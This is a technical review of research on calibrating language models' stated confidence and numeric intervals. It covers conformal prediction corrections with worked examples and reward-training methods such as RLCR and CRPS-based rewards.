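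The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. This improves calibration, but when the open models give their confidence as percentages or in words, calibration error falls by almost exactly as much as average confidence. When a model is overconfident at every level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so lowering all its figures reduces the error by the same amount. Only one option in four was right, so confidence could fall a long way and still exceed accuracy. The researchers found no clear general difference between right and wrong answers in how much confidence changed, although the largest drops were for some of the wrong ones.

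The prompts differed in wording as well as in the author. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which may explain part of the effect. Neither prompt asked for more or less confidence, yet GPT-5.2's stated percentage differed by 11 points between them. A shift of that size after an instruction to be careful would therefore be weak evidence that the model had understood the instruction.

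When a model judges its own 95% intervals, its judgment could change depending only on who appears to have written them. A researcher running such a test would have to show the intervals both as the model's own and as someone else's.

### Thinking again

Pawitan and Holmes also measured confidence by how often models kept their answer when asked to reconsider it. One prompt was simply "Please think again carefully". The other said that the researchers always ask their model to double-check its answers, and it came after a request for a confidence score. These are the results on the questions about cause and effect:

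| Model | First answers correct | Confidence of 95 or more | Kept answer, simple request | Kept answer, routine check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 40% | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 71% | 78% | 39% | 65% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 68% | 86% | 13% | 98% |

Mistral Large 2 changed nearly all its answers after one request and almost none after the other. If keeping an answer is a sign of confidence, the change in wording raised the model's confidence in the same set of answers from almost none to almost complete. The two requests also differed in whether the model had just stated a high score, which may have made it less likely to change its answers.

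Asking a model to reconsider its answers could raise its confidence without improving its accuracy. After reconsidering, GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 95 or more for 66% of its answers, up from 40%, but its accuracy stayed at 67%. Mistral Large 2 became slightly less confident, and its accuracy didn't change either.

### Why widening an interval is a stricter test

An instruction to be cautious doesn't specify how much a model should lower its confidence, so a model can follow it by going from 90% to 85% or to 50%. Asking for a 95% interval and then a 60% interval is a stricter test. If the model's belief is normally distributed, the 95% interval should be 2.33 times as wide as the 60% interval, so a researcher can tell whether the model adjusted the width too little or too much.

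A shift in average confidence can also improve measured calibration without making the stated confidence much more useful. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer and gets 95 of 100 easy questions and 45 of 100 hard ones right. When told to be cautious, it gives 70% to every answer instead. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its calibration error falls from 20 points to zero. But it is now underconfident by 25 points on the easy questions and still overconfident on the hard ones, also by 25 points.

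Researchers can produce this kind of shift in stated confidence without any instruction. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's activations at high and low stated confidence, then added a multiple of the difference while the model was stating its confidence. Average confidence rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. Changing a model's internal activity can therefore raise or lower the confidence it states, but this doesn't require any information about which answers are wrong.

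When prompted to be very cautious, GPT-3.5 only had to write smaller numbers for its confidence. To give an interval of the right relative width, a model has to turn a particular percentage into suitable bounds. Even that doesn't fully prove that the model can assess its own uncertainty, because it could have learned a customary margin for each confidence level.

That difference may explain why GPT-3.5 lowered its stated confidence by 20 points in Zhou and colleagues' study, while GPT-3.5-turbo's coverage stayed flat in Bahaj and colleagues' test. A researcher could check this by asking for "a very cautious range" instead of a 95% interval. If the range became much wider, that would mean the model can adjust its intervals and only has trouble with the percentage.

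### Answering only above a threshold

A confidence threshold is closer to a requested confidence level. The experimenter tells the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% sure, and otherwise to say that it doesn't know. The experimenter can change the threshold without changing the question.

A scoring rule can make the threshold t worth following. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, it can expect to earn

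p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. As with the interval score, mistakes become more expensive as the level rises. The table shows what a perfectly calibrated model should do if its chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

| Threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Questions answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 75% |
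| 75% | 3 | 25% | 88% |
| 90% | 9 | 10% | 95% |

When a model is told to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, its accuracy on the questions it answers should be higher than the threshold, because it will be much surer of some answers than the threshold requires. If it answers fewer questions as the threshold rises but its accuracy stays at 50%, it is responding to the instruction but choosing at random which questions to skip.

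Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o doesn't choose at random which questions to decline. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the model's confidence without an option to abstain, then repeated the questions with one. The confidence measured in the first phase predicted which questions the model would decline in the second. It declined 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong, so 69% of the answers it gave were right.

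In that phase, the model chose its own threshold. An accuracy of 69% would be too low if the prompt had asked for answers only above 90% confidence, but it could be reasonable for a threshold of 50%. A later phase gave the model specific thresholds, and the paper presents this as direct support for its account that the model first forms a confidence level and then compares it with a threshold.

Training may make abstaining harder. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites 2025 work by Kalai and colleagues showing that models learn to predict an answer, even a wrong one, rather than recognise that they don't know. A model could then answer too often at every confidence threshold but still answer less often at 90% than at 50%. Similarly, its intervals could widen and still be too narrow.

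A model that followed thresholds well might still give poor intervals. It can decline a question about next year's silver deficit just by recognising that a single guess is unlikely to be right, but to give a 90% interval it also has to judge how many million ounces its guess could be off by.

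## What makes the intervals contain the truth as often as they claim?

Conformal prediction can correct overprecise intervals without changing the model. It widens the intervals by an amount calculated from the model's errors on questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues used it on FermiEval, and Hobor and colleagues on their questions about population statistics. Conformal prediction has come closer to the requested coverage than any other remedy researchers have tried on stated intervals.

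### Nine questions with known answers

Suppose we want 80% intervals for percentages, such as the share of adults who smoke in various countries. We first ask the model for 80% intervals on nine questions whose answers we already know. For each of these calibration questions, we measure how far the true value lies outside the interval. If it lies inside, the error is negative, and its size is the distance to the nearer bound. Sorted from smallest to largest, the errors might look like this:

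| Rank | Model's interval | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 to 70 | 65 | −5 |
| 2 | 40 to 50 | 44 | −4 |
| 3 | 10 to 20 | 18 | −2 |
| 4 | 25 to 35 | 34 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 to 15 | 17 | 2 |
| 6 | 30 to 40 | 27 | 3 |
| 7 | 50 to 60 | 66 | 6 |
| 8 | 70 to 80 | 61 | 9 |
| 9 | 20 to 30 | 45 | 15 |

The intervals contain only four of the nine true values. To find how far to extend them, we multiply the requested level by one more than the number of calibration questions, which gives 0.80 × 10 = 8, and take the eighth smallest error. If the result isn't a whole number, we round it up. The eighth smallest error is 9, so we move both bounds of every new interval outwards by 9 points. If the model answers "35 to 45" to a new question, we report 26 to 54.

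The "plus one" stands for the new question. If that question is of the same kind as the other nine, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth when all ten errors are ordered from smallest to largest. If it ranks among the first eight, it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the known errors, so the extended interval contains the truth. This happens with 80% probability, however the errors are distributed and however bad the model's intervals were.

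The method can also narrow intervals that are too wide, because the ranked error is then negative and the bounds move inwards. This would have happened to GPT-4o-mini's 60% intervals on MMLU, which contained 69% of the answers.

### How many known answers does a high level need?

For a 90% interval, the rank in this example is 9, so the largest error sets the extension. For a 95% interval, it is 9.5, which rounds up to 10, and there is no tenth error. Nine questions can't support a 95% guarantee, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the new question will produce a larger error than any of them. The largest of n errors guarantees coverage of n/(n + 1), which gives these minimums:

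| Requested level | Calibration questions needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.8% | 499 |

With the minimum number of calibration questions, the single largest error determines how far every new interval is extended. Epstein and colleagues had 500 calibration questions, so the fifth-largest error determined the extension for 99% intervals and the largest determined it for 99.8% intervals.

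Hobor and colleagues calibrated separately for each combination of model, reasoning effort and source, using 30% of the answers. That gave them about 30 calibration questions per combination, or fewer if the model had given invalid answers. With 30 questions, the largest error among them determines how far a 95% interval is extended.

They recommend at least 15 calibration questions, though a 95% guarantee needs 19. Setting the intervals by the largest of 15 errors guarantees 94% coverage on average. The one-point shortfall matters little, but the chance selection of questions matters more. About 1 in 20 sets of 15 questions will happen to contain only small errors and leave later coverage below 82%. With 30 questions, that threshold rises to about 90%, and with 500 it rises to about 93%.

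*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which applies conformal methods to models' ratings of texts, reports that the intervals often fell short of 90% coverage, partly because the calibration sets were small. Moving the bounds outwards to include more of the possible ratings improved coverage and widened the intervals only slightly.

### A fixed or a proportional extension

On FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues extended both ends of every interval for a given model and confidence level by the same number of powers of ten. Extending an interval by one power divides the lower bound by ten and multiplies the upper bound by ten, so the same correction works for quantities of any size.

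Hobor and colleagues needed another method because their questions mixed percentages with salaries in the thousands. For each question, they divided the distance between the model's best estimate and the true value by the width of the stated interval. They then selected one of these ratios by rank. Each new interval extended from the best estimate in both directions by that ratio times the stated width.

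For example, a model might estimate that 38% of people have a condition, with an interval of 36 to 40%. The interval is 4 points wide, so a ratio of 3 gives a margin of 12 points on either side, or an interval of 26 to 50%. This is six times as wide as the original, because the original margin was only half the interval's width. Hobor and colleagues report that the ratios were typically 2 to 5 and say the intervals needed to be 2 to 5 times as wide, but by their formula the intervals needed to be 4 to 10 times as wide.

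Extending intervals in proportion to their width works well if the model gives wider intervals where its errors are larger. Suppose it answers "49 to 51" to one question and "40 to 60" to another. Tripling the widths gives 47 to 53 and 20 to 80, which preserves the model's judgement that the second question is much harder. But if the questions are equally hard, tripling exaggerates a meaningless difference in width. Extending each end by 10 points instead gives 39 to 61 and 30 to 70. This is better if the questions are equally hard, but it makes the first interval needlessly wide if the model had good reason to be confident in that answer.

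Tripling an interval's width also has no effect when the width is zero, as in "3 to 3". FermiEval allows such answers, so extending intervals by a fixed amount suits that benchmark better.

### How much the corrections helped

After the correction, all the models that Epstein and colleagues tested had close to the requested coverage. Their interval scores, for which lower is better, also improved:

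| Model | Corrected score at 90% | Corrected score at 95% | Corrected score at 99% | Fall at the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.78 | 42.68 | 108.98 | 26, 23 and 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.57 | 43.62 | 122.24 | 30, 32 and 62% |
| Grok | 23.32 | 42.57 | 125.31 | 19, 28 and 61% |

The average score across the three models fell by 25% at the 90% confidence level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The paper's abstract gives a single figure of 54%, which matches GPT-4o-mini's result at 99% rather than the average.

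The better scores follow almost automatically from the better coverage. For 99% intervals, widening every interval by the same amount lowers the average score as long as more than 1% of the answers still lie outside. The fixed extension that gives 99% coverage therefore also gives the lowest score, at least on the calibration questions.

Intervals can contain the truth as often as they claim and still be too wide to be useful. If GPT-4o-mini's corrected 99% intervals missed 1% of the answers, its score of 108.98 is the average width of the intervals plus twice the average distance between the missed answers and their intervals. For example, if the missed answers lay 30 powers of ten outside, the average interval would span 49 powers of ten.

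In the test by Hobor and colleagues, coverage rose from between 9% and 44% to nearly 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and source.

### Why corrected intervals follow the requested level

In the nine-question example, the model gave one interval for the new question, 35 to 45. The same list of errors can turn that answer into an interval at several levels:

| Level wanted | Error used | Interval reported |
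|---|---|---|
| 60% | sixth smallest, 3 | 32 to 48 |
| 80% | eighth smallest, 9 | 26 to 54 |
| 90% | ninth smallest, 15 | 20 to 60 |

The reported intervals widen as the confidence level rises only because higher levels use higher-ranked errors from the calibration data, which are larger. The intervals would still have the right coverage at every level if the model's answers did not depend on the percentage in the prompt.

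Corrected intervals therefore can't show whether a model is able to adjust its uncertainty when told to, so a test of that ability has to compare the model's intervals before any correction. Qin and Andriushchenko similarly describe conformal prediction as wrapping an existing predictor, which doesn't test whether a model can produce calibrated intervals itself.

Where the widening comes from may not matter to someone who only needs reliable ranges and has plenty of similar questions with known answers. It does matter when a person asks a chatbot a one-off question, because that question has no calibration set.

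### When the questions change

The coverage guarantee is an average over questions like those in the calibration set, so corrected intervals can still be too narrow for hard questions and too wide for easy ones. Calibrating separately for each kind of question reduces this problem, but each kind then needs its own questions with known answers. In the test by Hobor and colleagues, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave only about 45 valid answers at low effort, which would leave around three calibration questions per source. A correction based on the largest of three errors guarantees only 75% coverage.

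The guarantee no longer holds if the new questions differ from the calibration questions. Suppose corrected intervals have 95% coverage and the errors follow a bell curve. If errors on the new questions are 1.5 times as large and the intervals stay the same width, coverage falls to 81%. If the errors are twice as large, it falls to 67%.

Forecasts are especially vulnerable to outdated corrections. A correction to interval widths based on last year's metal markets will be too small if this year's are more volatile, and the forecaster will find out only after the outcomes are known. Changing the model or the prompt can also change the errors, so the correction may no longer fit.

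### Merging several answers

Merging repeated answers needs no calibration set. Bahaj and colleagues merged GPT-4o-mini's plain-prompt intervals in several ways, including averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds, and taking the full range from the lowest bound to the highest. The table shows coverage, averaged over the five requested levels for one interval and for three. Each set of nine combined intervals requested at different levels.

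| Questions | One interval | Average of three | Average of nine | Full range of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 18.3% | 18.7% | 19.2% | 55.0% |
| Medical | 60.3% | 56.5% | 53.2% | 81.8% |
| MMLU | 68.0% | 65.2% | 61.8% | 84.6% |

Averaging barely helped on FinQA and lowered coverage on the other two sets. An averaged interval is only as wide as the average of the originals, and one bad answer can pull it away from the true value. Suppose the true value is 16 and the model answers "10 to 20", "14 to 24" and "30 to 40". Two of the three intervals contain 16, but the average of all three, 18 to 28, doesn't, while the full range from 10 to 40 does.

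Giving narrower intervals more weight lowered coverage, which fell to 45% on the medical questions and 34% on MMLU with nine answers. If narrowness had been a good sign of accuracy, coverage should have fallen less. The weights may also have caused problems because they divide by the interval's width, which is impossible when the width is zero, as in "3 to 3".

Taking the full range helped because it widened the intervals, but it doesn't account for the confidence level the user wants. Coverage of 82% on the medical questions is too high for a 60% interval and too low for a 95% one. Even when Bahaj and colleagues merged only answers from the same confidence level, coverage on MMLU was 76.5% for requested 60% intervals and 75.8% for requested 95% intervals. A researcher could choose how many answers to merge by checking coverage on questions with known answers, but that would be another correction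 made outside the model.

Merging intervals seems to work better when they already have roughly the right coverage. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) combines conformal intervals from several models rating the same text. Combining them generally preserved or improved coverage and kept the intervals fairly narrow.

### Rewarding a good spread of answers

Training might teach a model to widen its own intervals. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program could use the interval score. Half the prompts could request 60% intervals, with a penalty of 5 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value, and the other half could request 95% intervals, with a penalty of 40 times that distance. A model that gave the same interval at both levels would score lower than it could by adjusting the width.

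No published study seems to have trained a language model to state intervals at requested levels in this way. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) includes coverage and an interval score in its reward, but its model works with tables of numbers instead of text.

The closest work on language models trains the spread of repeated estimates. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, had Qwen3-4B predict quantities such as how much memory a program uses or how well a molecule dissolves. For each question, they sampled 12 estimates and scored them together with the continuous ranked probability score, the measure that Renda and colleagues used for whole distributions. The reward is

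reward = −(average distance from the truth) + ½ × (average distance between the estimates)

where the second average runs over all ordered pairs, including each estimate paired with itself.

Park and colleagues give an example with a true value of 5 and estimates of 3, 4 and 8. The average distance from the truth is 2 and the average distance between the estimates is 2.22, so the reward is −0.89. Three identical estimates of 4 would score −1, although each is closer to the truth than 3 or 8.

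To decide which estimates to encourage, the training method removes each one in turn and measures how much the reward falls. Removing the estimate of 8 lowers the reward by 0.36, while removing the estimate of 3 lowers it by 0.11. The estimate of 8 gets more credit because it is the only one above the true value. A reward based on each estimate's squared error would give it the least credit.

They compared coverage on five sets of questions after applying the same statistical correction to the spread of every model's estimates. Coverage of the 90% intervals differed from 90% by an average of 3 percentage points with the new reward, 15 points after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, and 42 points with the squared-error reward. The two larger gaps must come mainly from intervals that were too narrow, since coverage can't be more than 10 points above 90%. Rewarding each estimate separately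 seems to have made the model repeat nearly the same number.

This is good evidence that training, with some outside correction, can make a model's answers vary by about the right amount. But the model still writes one number at a time, and researchers calculate the interval from many samples. The model hasn't learned to state a range, or to widen one when a prompt asks for a 95% interval instead of a 60% one.

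The probes in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* learn to predict percentiles directly by minimizing the pinball loss. For the 95th percentile, this loss penalizes a prediction that is too low 19 times as much per unit as one that is too high. But the probes learn from the model's own answers instead of the true values, so they can't correct the model's overprecision.

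### Rewarding honest confidence

Training for verbalized confidence is more advanced. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RLCR, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.9² = −0.81. The expected reward is always highest when the model states its true chance of being right. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.36 points if it states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%.

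According to the paper, its method trains one confidence figure per answer because scoring every possible answer is usually impractical. The interval score would avoid that problem for numerical questions, since it needs only two bounds and the true value.

Training has to reward accuracy as well as calibration. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a model trained only for calibration could give wrong answers with low confidence and still earn a high reward. An interval score partly protects against this because it penalizes wide intervals, which a model needs when it knows less.

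Finlay and colleagues train a model to give two confidence figures. Before reasoning, the model predicts how often it will solve the problem, and afterwards it estimates how likely its answer is to be correct. For a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, this cut calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single figure.

Reward training can reinforce only what a model already does. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) describes this weakness. In three open models, fewer than 5% of the answers came with a stated confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. If a model almost never states 30%, it rarely receives the higher reward that 30% would have earned, so training does little to reinforce that choice.

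After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still mostly stated high confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of math problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a round of fine-tuning before the reward training. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 60% of the answers are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model also learns to state low confidence. The table shows Qwen3-8B's calibration error in percentage points.

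| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 46.9 |
| RLCR only | 14.5 | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 8.6 | 18.2 |

Fine-tuning alone reduced the error about as much as RLCR on mathematics and more on other subjects. But on those other subjects, it made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 65.7% to 61.2%. With both stages, AUROC rose to 71.3%.

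All the training questions were mathematical, and the error on other subjects stayed about twice as large even after both stages. Like a conformal correction, calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to another. Training on more varied questions might help. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains Qwen3-32B on real events, scoring its forecasts once the outcomes are known, but the model gives probabilities, not ranges. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) extends the reward to cover the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

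The same weakness could affect training for intervals. If a model always adds a margin of about 20%, whatever the requested confidence level, it will rarely produce the 50% margin that a 95% interval might need, so training will have few such intervals to reinforce. Fine-tuning on intervals of many widths could come first, as in Wang and colleagues' method.

Such training could also teach the model a standard margin for each confidence level without improving its judgement of individual questions. One check would be to train the model only at 60% and 95%, then request 80% intervals. If its beliefs follow a normal distribution, these should be about 1.5 times as wide as its 60% intervals. A second check would be whether, at the same confidence level, the model gives wider intervals on questions where its errors are larger.
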